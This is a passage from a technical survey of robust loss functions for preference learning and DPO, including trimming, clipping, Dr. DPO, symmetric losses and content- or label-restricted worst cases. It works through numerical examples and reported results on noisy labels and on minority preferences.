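The worst-case losses did better on clean data and near-tie errors, and worse when a clearly inferior response was ranked first. That fits their emphasis on high-loss pairs, because top-rank errors produce confidently misranked pairs and near-tie errors produce pairs with moderate losses. The differences are small, however, and the pattern does not hold for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, where both worst-case losses trailed standard DPO on clean data and exponential weights did best when 40% of the rankings had top-rank errors.

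### Trimming the hardest examples

Zhai and colleagues propose removing the most extreme losses before computing the worst case. Each training step of their method, also called DORO, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of n examples, compute their losses and sort them.
2. Drop the fraction t with the highest losses, rounding the number of examples down.
3. Find the CVaR or chi-square threshold η for the examples that remain.
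4. Take a gradient step on the worst-case loss over those examples.

In the running batch, with losses 0.049, 0.201, 0.474, 0.974 and 2.127, trimming t = 20% removes the hardest pair, whose loss is 2.127. CVaR at 40% over the other four gives a weight of 0.625 to the loss of 0.974 and 0.375 to the loss of 0.474. The objective falls from 1.55 to 0.79, close to the mean of all five losses, 0.765. Rounding can prevent trimming in small batches, since any t below 6.25% removes nothing from a batch of 16 pairs.

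The guarantee assumes that a fraction ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution and the rest from a clean one, and that t is at least ε. If the loss has a bounded second moment σ² on the clean data, the clean CVaR of the DORO solution exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times σ√ε. No method can improve that rate in general. A second theorem shows that the mean loss of the worst-served group, whose share of the clean data is at least α, is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and 3(σ/α)√(ε/(1 - ε)).

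The second bound is loose for preference pairs. With 1% outliers, a 10% group and σ = 1, the bound is at least 3.0, more than four times the loss of a coin-flip prediction.

Trimming helped in practice. The table gives percent accuracy on the worst-served group, with 95% confidence intervals. COMPAS has four overlapping groups, and the other two datasets have 16 each.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
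|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

The largest gain is for CVaR on CelebA. Trimming also made training on CelebA more stable, reducing the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square, compared with 0.7 for average-loss training. The researchers chose α and t on a validation set with group labels. They report that choosing a model without such labels is very hard, and that picking the one with the lowest CVaR or trimmed CVaR did not work well. *Contextures*, a later thesis that covers DORO, concludes that heuristic reweighting usually does not work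 as expected under distribution shift.

Trimmed CVaR averages the losses between two quantiles, leaving out both the smallest and the largest. In *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, You and Liu (2026) prove that a small change in the data distribution causes only a small change in the fitted regression model if and only if the objective trims the largest losses. Trimming the smallest losses, as CVaR does, does not affect this property. Their setting allows unbounded inputs and outcomes, so a single outlier can distort the fit more than in a reward model, where the Bradley-Terry gradient factor never exceeds 1.

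### The trimmed support vector machine

Kanamori and colleagues apply the same idea to the ν-SVM. Their version drops the fraction t of examples with the most negative margins and averages the rest of the tail, up to level ν. In the running batch, with t = 0.2 and ν = 0.6, it drops the margin of -2 and averages the next two, -0.5 and 0.5. The result is 0, compared with 1.25 for CVaR of the negated margins at 40%.

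They measure robustness by the breakdown point, the largest fraction of training examples that an adversary can replace with anything while the solution stays bounded. Let r be the share of the rarer class in ordinary two-class data, and let t be below r/2. Replacing a fraction t of the examples leaves the solution's norm bounded exactly when

ν - t ≤ 2(r - 2t).

With balanced classes and t = 0.1, ν can be at most 0.7. In simulations with 200 points, the norm grew large and the test error approached 50% when the parameters violated this condition.

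Preference pairs form a single class, and a counting argument gives the corresponding condition. After trimming, each pair can carry at most 1/((ν - t)n) of the weight. In the worst case, an adversary replaces tn pairs and the method trims tn genuine pairs instead of the replaced ones, which leaves (1 - 2t)n genuine pairs. These can carry all the weight only if 1 - 2t ≥ ν - t, which simplifies to ν ≤ 1 - t.

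A bounded solution may not be useful. For example, w = 0 is bounded but scores all responses alike. The trimmed problem is also not convex. The algorithm starts from an initial model, drops the pairs that model ranks worst, refits and repeats, so its result can depend on the initial model.

### Clipping the weights

Instead of dropping the hardest examples, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, limit how much weight they can get. They multiply each example's gradient by

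exp(min(loss, c)/(c + 1)),

where c is the clipping level. This is an exponential weight with temperature c + 1 that stops growing once the loss reaches c. No example can get more than e, or about 2.7, times the weight of another, whatever the value of c. As with focal loss, small batches introduce no bias.

At c = 1, every pair with a margin below -0.54 gets the same weight, 1.65 times that of a pair with no loss. In the running batch, the hardest pair gets 25% of the total weight, compared with 20% under the average loss and 56% under exponential weights at λ = 1. In the example with 10% flips and margins of 2 and -2, the flipped pairs get 15% of the weight, compared with 50% under CVaR at 20%.

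Kumar and colleagues found that removing the clipping lowered ImageNet classification accuracy by about one point. They also trained on CIFAR-10 with up to 40% of the labels flipped. With 40% flipped, accuracy was 70.8% for the average loss, 73.2% for TERM, a method with unclipped exponential weights, and 88.9% for clipped weights. TERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs must have collapsed.

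Clipping can't easily explain the 18-point gain over the average loss. Clipped weights never decrease as the loss grows, so they weight a mislabeled image at least as heavily, relative to a clean one, as the average loss does. Something else, perhaps a difference in tuning, must account for the gain. The comparison with TERM is better evidence that limiting the weights prevents collapse.

### If the trimmed pairs are a real minority

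The 90/10 comparison shows what each remedy does when the 10% are people with a different preference. The last column is the Bradley-Terry loss for that 10% at the best margin.

| Training | Best margin | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 1 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Clipped exponential weights, c = 1 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| CVaR at 50% after trimming 5% | 2.14 | 2.25 |
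| CVaR at 50% after trimming 10% | no limit | no limit |

Trimming 5% discards half of the minority's labels and almost undoes the effect of CVaR. Trimming 10% discards all of them, so the remaining data look unanimous and the margin grows as long as training continues. This result would be right if the discarded labels were misclicks, but for a real minority it is worse than the average loss, which keeps the margin at 2.20. The trimmed ν-SVM with t = 0.1 discards the same labels, and only its norm penalty limits the margin.

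Clipping keeps every label but removes most of the extra emphasis on the hardest pairs, and the minority's loss falls only from 2.30 to 1.93. It offers no guarantee for a subpopulation of any particular size, and misclicks still get slightly more weight than under the average loss.

Trimming can also stop a model from learning a rare kind of pair that it could have learned. If the method drops these pairs early in training, when their losses are high, they contribute no gradient, their losses stay high, and the method drops them again in later batches. DORO's guarantee does not rule this out, because it covers only groups within the clean distribution. If a rare kind makes up 10% of the data and t is 10%, the theorem's assumptions also hold with the rare kind as the outlier distribution.

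Trimming is safest when errors are much rarer than the smallest group worth protecting. On CelebA, with α fixed at 0.2, accuracy on the worst-served group rose as the trimming share increased to 0.5%, then fell. The smallest group was about 0.8% of the data. Preference data may have error rates of 10% or more and minorities of about the same size, so trimming enough to remove the errors could remove the minority too.

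## Losses that trust the easy pairs

Trimming and clipping limit how much weight the hardest pairs can get. Several methods for noisy preference data go further and give a pair less weight the more strongly the model disagrees with its label. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it also reduces the weight of correctly labeled pairs of a kind the model has not learned yet, which are the pairs it most needs to learn from.

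### Dr. DPO optimizes a best case

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for Distributionally Robustifying DPO. They describe it as training against worst-case versions of the preference data. Their equation is

maximize over permitted q [ q_1 log sigmoid(m_1) + ... + q_n log sigmoid(m_n) ],

with q inside a Kullback-Leibler ball around equal weights. But log sigmoid(m) is the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss, so the weights that maximize this sum give the smallest expected loss in the ball. The result is a best case, with exponential weights of the opposite sign:

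q_i = exp(-loss_i/λ) / sum of exp(-loss_j/λ).

The policy then minimizes -λ log(mean of exp(-loss_i/λ)). Wu and colleagues write β' for λ and use 1 as the default. As λ grows, the weights become more equal and the method approaches ordinary DPO.

Wu and colleagues give a toy example of two pairs with log-likelihoods -0.1 and -1.0, where the second pair is flipped. At λ = 0.1 the relative weights are 2.0 and 0.0, and the weighted sum is -0.2, compared with -1.1 under equal weights. They take the higher sum as a sign that the weights are a worst case. But the loss is the negative of this sum, so it has dropped from 1.1 to 0.2, while true worst-case weights would raise it to 2.0. At the default λ = 1 the relative weights are less extreme, at 1.42 and 0.58.

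The table compares the two signs on the running batch at λ = 1.

| Margin | Loss | Worst-case weight | Dr. DPO weight | Share of gradient, Bradley-Terry | Share of gradient, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 2% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 18% | 31% |
| -0.5 | 0.974 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 29% | 31% |
| -2 | 2.127 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 42% | 14% |

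The expected loss under the Dr. DPO weights is 0.39, about half the unweighted mean of 0.765. The easiest pair gets the most weight but little gradient. At λ = 1, a pair with margin m has a weight proportional to sigmoid(m) and a Bradley-Terry factor of sigmoid(-m). Its gradient scales with their product, which is largest at a margin of zero and falls equally on either side.

The sign also affects the guarantee. Wu and colleagues state a theorem that the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound for the loss on a shifted dataset, but their proof gives a lower bound for that loss, because it bounds the log-likelihood from above. For any reweighting within radius r, the expected loss is at least the Dr. DPO loss minus λr, so the result does not limit how high the loss on a subpopulation can be.

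### Random flips leave the minimum in place

At λ = 1, exp(-loss) is the probability sigmoid(m) that the model gives to the recorded label. The objective becomes

-log(mean of sigmoid(m_i)).

Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the mean of sigmoid(-m), known as the sigmoid loss. It is a smooth version of the error rate.

The sigmoid loss is symmetric, meaning that the losses at m and -m add up to a constant, here 1. If S is its mean on clean labels and a random fraction ε of the labels flips, the expected mean becomes

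(1 - ε) S + ε (1 - S) = ε + (1 - 2ε) S.

This expression rises with S when ε is below one half, so the flips don't change the ranking of models. They can change it under the Bradley-Terry loss, because flipping a pair with margin m raises its loss by exactly m. Random flips therefore add ε times the mean margin, which penalizes confident models. Suppose one model has a margin of 2 on every clean pair and another has a margin of 1. Their clean Bradley-Terry losses are 0.127 and 0.313. With 20% flips the losses become 0.527 and 0.513, so the worse model has the lower loss. Under the sigmoid loss with the same flips, the first model still has the lower loss, at 0.272 against 0.361.

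Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove this invariance for preference pairs and every symmetric loss. They extend it to error rates that depend on which response came first. Swapping the two responses also swaps the label, so they treat such errors as uniform flips at the average rate. This only works if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. One of their motivating cases is an annotator who favors GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 regardless of quality. Those errors fall only on pairs that GPT-3.5 should have won, and swapping positions does not make them uniform.

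Nishimori and colleagues also note that real error rates probably vary, since annotators confuse similar responses more often. If pair i has error rate ε_i, it counts 1 - 2ε_i times as much as a clean pair. A model that can fit everything still ranks each pair correctly if every rate is below one half, but a limited model gives up accuracy on the noisier kinds of comparison first.

### Preference strength is lost

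A loss that ignores random flips also ignores a steady minority, because the two produce the same anonymous labels. Suppose a fraction 1 - ε of annotators prefers response A. For λ above 1, setting the derivative of the Dr. DPO objective to zero gives the best margin

m = λ/(λ - 1) × log((1 - ε)/ε).

This is the earlier formula for worst-case exponential weights with the sign of λ reversed. If λ ≤ 1, the best margin is infinite whenever A has any majority.

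| λ | Best margin, 90/10 split | Best margin, 60/40 split | Minority's Bradley-Terry loss, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary DPO) | 2.20 | 0.41 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 0.45 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 0.81 | 4.41 |
| 1 (Dr. DPO default) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

In practice, training stops long before the margins diverge, and margins grow more slowly for closer splits. At a margin of zero, the average gradient of the sigmoid loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.20 for the 90/10 split and 0.05 for the 60/40 split. How strongly people prefer A affects how fast the margin grows but not its limit.

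Nishimori and colleagues accept this trade. They prove that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, a policy optimized against it with the usual penalty improves on the reference model, whatever the size of the rewards. Improving on the reference model is a weak target, though, because the size of the rewards still determines the relative weight of each prompt in the optimization.

A method called rDPO keeps preference strength, but the developer has to supply the flip rate ε. Its loss is

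[(1 - ε) loss(m) - ε loss(-m)] / (1 - 2ε),

whose expected value under random flips is the clean Bradley-Terry loss. With ε set to 10%, a 60/40 split has a best margin of 0.51, slightly above the usual 0.41. A 90/10 split looks unanimous, and its margin again has no limit.

### Results with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for one epoch on HH-RLHF after flipping a share of the labels at random. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

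| Training | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads at every flip rate, by 2.6 points at 0% and 3.6 at 40%, so most of its lead exists before any labels are flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead on the original labels to errors already in the dataset, which is plausible for HH-RLHF, but disputed pairs would explain it equally well.

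The win rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answer to the dataset's chosen response in 56.7% of cases with no labels flipped and in 61.7% with 40% of the labels flipped, while DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Resistance to noise can explain a smaller decline than DPO's, but not an improvement. When the researchers masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens instead of flipping labels, Dr. DPO was 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than DPO.

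KLDPO, which uses the same kind of ball to shift weight toward the hard pairs, also beat DPO on most tests. Its labels came from a reward model and probably contained few gross errors, so the two findings are compatible. Together they mean that a developer cannot tell from a paper's phrase "distributionally robust DPO" which pairs gain weight.

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit tends to win. On clean labels, accuracy was 89.8% for the Bradley-Terry loss and 91.2% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% of labels flipped, it was 58.3% and 68.8%. The unhinged loss, 1 - m, which just raises the mean margin, is also symmetric but reached only 77.7% on clean labels, so symmetry alone was not enough. Training ran for 100 epochs, long enough for the model to memorize wrong labels, so these gaps are probably larger than they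 would be after one epoch.

They then trained Llama-3.2-3B for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers with reference responses. The ramp loss in the table is a straight line for margins between -1 and 1 and flat outside that range.

| Training | HH, 0% flipped | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
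| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO in every column, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. Its lead is larger with 20% flips than with none, and about the same at 40% as at 20%. The ramp loss does slightly better than the sigmoid loss on HH with 20% flips. The significance tests cover ten rounds of sampling answers, so they give little information about how much the result would change if the model were trained again.

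A related method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence behind DPO's likelihood with a more robust divergence. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that a flipped pair's influence on the trained model shrinks toward zero as the pair becomes more extreme, and they use the loss to find mislabeled pairs. The gradient of the sigmoid loss with respect to the margin shrinks in the same way.

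### FocalPO reverses the focal factor

Focal loss discounts easy pairs. *FocalPO* starts from evidence that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks before training, and it discounts those pairs instead. Its loss is -p^γ log p, where p = sigmoid(m), and its gradient is the Bradley-Terry gradient times

p^γ × (1 + γ log p).

At the recommended γ = 0.05, this factor is 0.995 for a margin of 3, 0.80 for a margin of -2 and 0.52 for a margin of -6. The hardest pair's share of the summed gradients in the running batch falls only slightly, from 42% to 38%. By the formula, the gradient at this setting peaks at a margin of about -2.2, whereas *FocalPO* describes it as bell-shaped with a peak near zero.

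Larger values of γ are risky. At γ = 1 the factor is negative for margins below -0.54, so training would push these misranked pairs further in the wrong direction.

In the experiments, emphasizing misranked pairs with the standard factor (1 - p)^γ at γ = 1 did worse than DPO, while emphasizing correctly ranked pairs with p^γ at γ = 0.05 did better. But the first setting is much stronger than the second. Relative to DPO, the first scales the gradient about 12 times as much for a pair at margin -2 as for a pair at margin 3, and the second about 0.8 times as much. A weaker emphasis on misranked pairs might have done as well as the second setting.

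On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points, respectively. The scores have no error bars, and Llama's 6.5-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is surprisingly large for such a small change in the gradients.

### Lower weight only for contradicted pairs

Dr. DPO and FocalPO change the gradient of every pair. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, leave a pair alone unless the model clearly contradicts its label. Each pair gets a reliability w between 0 and 1, and the probability of the recorded label becomes

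w p + (1 - w)(1 - p).

At w = 1 this is DPO. At w = 1/2 the pair has no effect, and below 1/2 the model trains on the reversed label. A penalty on -log w holds w at exactly 1 until the margin falls more than c robust standard deviations below zero. (The robust standard deviation is a rescaled median distance from the median margin, so a few extreme pairs cannot inflate it.)

With the settings Luo and colleagues used for language models, including c = 0.85, only the hardest pair in the running batch loses weight. Its margin of -2 is 1.35 robust standard deviations below zero, and its reliability settles at about 0.76, which is enough to cut its gradient factor from 0.88 to 0.18. At the lowest reliability these settings allow, 0.54, the factor would be 0.02.

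#### How much one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on finding flips. If a flip is as likely as not before the label is seen, the best possible guess from the true margin d and a single label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 12% at a margin of 2. Recovering every flip among n pairs requires margins of about log n on all of them. For the 19,852 pairs in their experiment, that is a margin of 9.9, at which one annotator in 20,000 would disagree. If a fixed share of the pairs has bounded margins, the chance of identifying the flips exactly goes to zero as the dataset grows.

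Lower flip rates make a flag less reliable. With 10% flips and a true margin of 2, a label that contradicts the margin is a flip only 45% of the time. In the other cases the annotator preferred the less popular response.

Their positive result, that the method recovers the right direction and the clear flips, holds when scores are linear in known features and the first DPO fit already points the right way. Luo and colleagues show that flips concentrated on certain features can violate the second condition even when they are a minority. DPO then learns the wrong direction from the flipped labels, and the reliability weights preserve this error.

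#### Results on a language model

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained for two epochs on UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a reward model preferred each method's answer to the answer from DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so 50 means the two are equally good. PLC-DPO is a competing method that blends each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label.

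| Training | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The win rates hardly depend on the flip rate, but finding the flipped pairs can't be the main reason. The reliability weights flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. At a flip rate of 10%, only 24% of the flagged pairs were flipped. PLC-DPO did just as well, although its corrections, recomputed from the final model, fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also beat DPO on the original labels. Reducing the influence of contradicted pairs in general may matter more than identifying the bad ones.

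Models trained with the reliability weights wrote answers that the judge liked better, but they ranked fewer held-out clean, human-style pairs correctly than models trained with DPO. At 0% flips, accuracy on these pairs was 65.1% with the reliability weights and 66.7% with DPO. At 30% flips, it was 61.2% and 65.3%.

### A kind of pair the model has not learned looks like noise

All these methods treat disagreement with the current model as evidence against the label. In the earlier example, 90 common pairs have a margin of 1.5 and 10 rare pairs have a margin of -2. The rare pairs account for 35% of the summed gradient factors under the Bradley-Terry loss and 7% under Dr. DPO at λ = 1.

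Longer training widens the difference between the two losses. If the common pairs reach a margin of 6 while the rare ones sink to -6, the Bradley-Terry gradient factors sum to 0.2 for the common pairs and 10 for the rare ones, so the rare pairs dominate the update. The sigmoid loss gives the same tiny gradient at 6 and at -6, so the common pairs still contribute nine times as much total gradient as the rare ones, and learning almost stops for both.

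The objective also ranks the wrong model first in the earlier comparison of Model A (loss of 0.30 on common pairs and 1.20 on a rare tenth) with Model B (0.36 and 0.68). At λ = 1, Dr. DPO gives A a loss of 0.361 and B a loss of 0.388, so A scores clearly better even though it does worse than guessing on the rare pairs.

Early training matters more than usual with these losses. DPO begins with equal losses, so Dr. DPO begins with equal weights, and the common pairs dominate the first updates. Luo and colleagues run plain DPO for the first 43 of 621 updates before lowering any weights. If the common pairs have pushed a rare kind of pair to negative margins by then, the rare pairs lose influence before the model has had much chance to learn from them. In the configuration that Luo and colleagues suggest for correcting labels, a pair more than 1.87 robust standard deviations below zero gets w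 = 0, which reverses its label. If that pair came from a real minority, the model would train on the opposite of the minority's preference.

None of the experiments in *FocalPO* or by Wu and colleagues, Nishimori and colleagues or Luo and colleagues measured this harm. The reported results are accuracy, win rates and benchmark scores over whole test sets, with no breakdown by kind of prompt or annotator. The closest measurement is the share of clean pairs that the reliability weights flagged, 11% to 13%, but Luo and colleagues did not examine which pairs those were. The language-model experiments also flipped labels at random, so no group of annotators consistently held the opposite preference.

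## Limiting the worst case to content or to labels

The worst-case weights described so far apply to whole preference pairs, so the adversary can raise the loss by upweighting either hard content (a prompt and its two responses) or unlucky labels. Narrower sets of reweightings let the adversary change either how common each kind of content is or the labels, but not both.

Suppose 90% of comparisons are of a common kind on which annotators split 90/10, and the model gives the majority's answer its best margin, 2.20. The other 10% are of a rare kind on which annotators agree, but the model ranks them wrongly with a margin of -0.5. CVaR at 10% then distributes its weight as follows:

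| Pairs | Share of data | Loss | Weight, whole pairs | Weight, content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common kind, majority label | 81% | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Common kind, minority label | 9% | 2.303 | 90% | 0 |
| Rare kind | 10% | 0.974 | 10% | 100% |

The whole-pair CVaR is 2.17 and puts most of its weight on labels that the model can fit only by fitting the majority's labels worse. The content-only CVaR is 0.97 and puts all of its weight on comparisons that the model could still learn.

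### A worst case over content

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, take the worst subpopulation of inputs after averaging over labels. For a comparison x on which a fraction p of annotators prefers response A, and to which the model gives a margin m in favor of A, the average loss is

L(x) = p log(1 + exp(-m)) + (1 - p) log(1 + exp(m)).

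The objective is the CVaR dual with L(x) in place of the loss on each pair:

minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × mean of (L(x) - η)+ ].

Averaging before taking the positive part never raises the result, so the content-only CVaR never exceeds the whole-pair CVaR. The coverage bound still holds for any subpopulation defined by content with a share of at least α.

The bound does not hold for a minority of annotators who judge the same comparisons as everyone else, because L(x) averages their labels with the majority's. If the 9% in the table were people with a lasting preference, the content-only objective would ignore them just as it ignores misclicks. Duchi and colleagues partly address this by having the developer assume that knowing a hidden variable, such as the type of annotator, would change the expected loss on an input by at most δ. At δ = 0 this gives the content-only objective, and as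 δ grows it approaches the whole-pair one. In the table, knowing that an annotator belongs to the minority raises the expected loss by 1.98, so δ would have to be at least that large.

A regression problem from the same paper illustrates the difference. The model predicts y as θx, with absolute error as the loss. For 85% of the points, x lies between 0 and 1 and y is x plus standard normal noise. For the other 15%, x lies between -1 and 0 and y is exactly -x. A slope of θ = 1 fits the majority and gives the minority a mean loss of 1.00. The whole-pair CVaR at 15% is 1.89, and three quarters of its weight goes to majority points with large noise. Averaging out the noise before taking the CVaR gives 1.16, which is much closer to the minority's loss.

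### Averaging over labels in practice

Preference datasets rarely contain L(x), but a developer can estimate it by asking several annotators to judge each comparison. Duchi and colleagues show that with n comparisons and k labels on each, the error of the estimated worst case shrinks as one over the square root of the smaller of n and k. Since k is usually much smaller than n, the number of labels per comparison limits the accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a 90/10 split and a margin of 2.20, so that L(x) is 0.325 everywhere and so is the content-only CVaR. The estimated CVaR at 10% is 2.30 with one label per comparison, 1.05 with three and 0.73 with ten. A few labels remove much of the excess, but the worst 10% still consists of comparisons where the minority's answer came up often by chance.

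Without repeated labels, an estimate needs an assumption that connects different comparisons. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss differs between two inputs by at most a constant L times the distance between them, and they limit the adversary to weights that also vary smoothly with the input. The adversary then can't raise the weight of one unlucky label without also raising the weight of similar inputs, whose labels are probably less unlucky. With L = 0 the method reduces to the average loss, and as L grows it approaches the whole-pair worst case.

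For preference pairs, the distance could be computed from the reward model's hidden states. But training files usually list the preferred response first, so a weight that depends on the order of the responses can depend on the label. A content-only adversary must therefore give a pair the same weight in either order.

The guarantee is weak for inputs with many dimensions. With n examples in d dimensions, the error bound shrinks as n^(-1/(d+1)) at best, so halving it at d = 10 takes 2,048 times as much data. The exact method also needs n² variables, which is 10 billion for 100,000 preference pairs. Results in simulations were better than the bound suggests. In a 50-dimensional version of the regression problem, the method did worse than whole-pair training when both had 100 examples, but better than both whole-pair and average-loss training when all three had more than 1,000.

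### Subtracting the unavoidable loss

Disputed comparisons still have a loss after averaging over labels. The smallest possible L(x) is the entropy of the annotators' split, H(p), which is log 2 (0.693) for an even split, 0.673 for 60/40, 0.325 for 90/10 and zero when annotators are unanimous.

These unavoidable losses can draw weight away from comparisons the model could still learn. Suppose annotators split evenly on 20% of comparisons, and the model correctly gives them a margin of zero. On another 10%, annotators agree, but the model has a margin of only 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. The content-only CVaR at 20% puts all its weight on the disputed comparisons, where the model's margin is already correct.

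A regret objective subtracts the best achievable loss before taking the worst case. For a model that could fit every comparison, the regret on comparison x is L(x) - H(p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the annotators' choices and the model's probabilities. In the example, the regret is zero on the disputed comparisons and 0.598 on the learnable ones, so the adversary puts more weight on the learnable ones.

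*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives the general version. For each permitted reweighting, regret is the model's loss minus the loss of the best available model for that reweighting. In one of the paper's examples, one data source always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner has to estimate both means with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

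| Estimate | Loss on constant source | Loss on noisy source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the worst-case loss gives 0.6, which only slightly reduces the loss on the noisy source, where even the true mean has a loss of 0.25. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives 0.3.

Regret is not always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang also describe a model A with a loss of 0.5 on one distribution and 0.9 on another, and a model B with a loss slightly above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. A third model has zero loss on the first distribution, so A and B both have their largest regret there. Minimizing the worst-case regret therefore selects A, although most people would choose B.

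Regret also doesn't help if the adversary can still reweight whole pairs. It could put all its weight on the misclicks, and the best model for that reweighting would learn the reversed labels with almost no loss. The regret on the misclicks would then be nearly as high as their ordinary loss. The method also takes a lot of computation because it has to fit a model for each reweighting. It therefore suits a short list of candidate reweightings, such as one for each data source, better than every subset of a given size.

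### A worst case over labels

The other narrow set leaves the weight of every comparison unchanged and lets the adversary flip its label with a probability of at most ρ. If the flip probability is ε, the expected loss on a pair with margin m is

(1 - ε) log(1 + exp(-m)) + ε log(1 + exp(m)).

A flip adds m to the loss, so this equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus εm. The adversary therefore uses the full probability ρ when m is positive and never flips the label when m is negative. The robust loss is

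log(1 + exp(-m)) + ρ (m)+.

*TPO* derives this formula and the best margin that follows from it. For positive m, the derivative is ρ - sigmoid(-m), which is zero at

m = log((1 - ρ)/ρ), if ρ < 1/2.

Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the margin of a pair with an undisputed label can grow without limit. Under the robust loss with ρ = 0.1, the best margin is 2.20, the same as if one annotator in ten had chosen the other response. When ρ is large enough, the best margin is zero.

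Label smoothing that gives the reversed label a share ε adds εm to the loss of every pair. When ε = ρ, label-only robustness adds the same term, but only for correctly ranked pairs, and the two have the same best margin. On a misranked pair with margin -2, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the loss from 2.127 to 1.927, whereas the worst case leaves it unchanged.

The penalty guards against overconfidence in labels that may be wrong, but it does not correct errors already in the data. If annotators agree on a comparison and 10% of its labels are then flipped, the best margin at ρ = 0.1 is 1.45, compared with 2.20 under the average loss.

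The penalty also does not protect a neglected subpopulation, because every comparison keeps its weight of 1/n. It can help one indirectly, but only if the common pairs already have positive margins. In the earlier example with 90 common pairs at margin 1.5 and 10 rare pairs at -2, a ρ of 0.1 cuts the common pairs' summed gradient factors from 16.4 to 7.4 and leaves the rare pairs' at 8.8. This does not bound the rare pairs' loss.

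### DPO-PRO and soft labels

If a dataset records how strongly annotators prefer a response, the adversary's range can depend on it. DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a soft label q, the estimated probability that annotators prefer response A. The adversary may choose any probability p with

(p - q)² / (q(1 - q)) ≤ ρ,

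which is a chi-square ball around q. It moves p by sqrt(ρ q(1 - q)) against the model's current preference, stopping at 0 or 1. As with a flipped label, the extra loss is the size of this move times the size of the margin, so the penalty is largest for disputed comparisons.

At ρ = 0.1, the best margin for a 90/10 comparison falls from 2.20 to 1.42, and the model learns no preference on comparisons with a majority below about 65%. With a single recorded label, q is 0 or 1, so the ball contains only q and the method reduces to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first.

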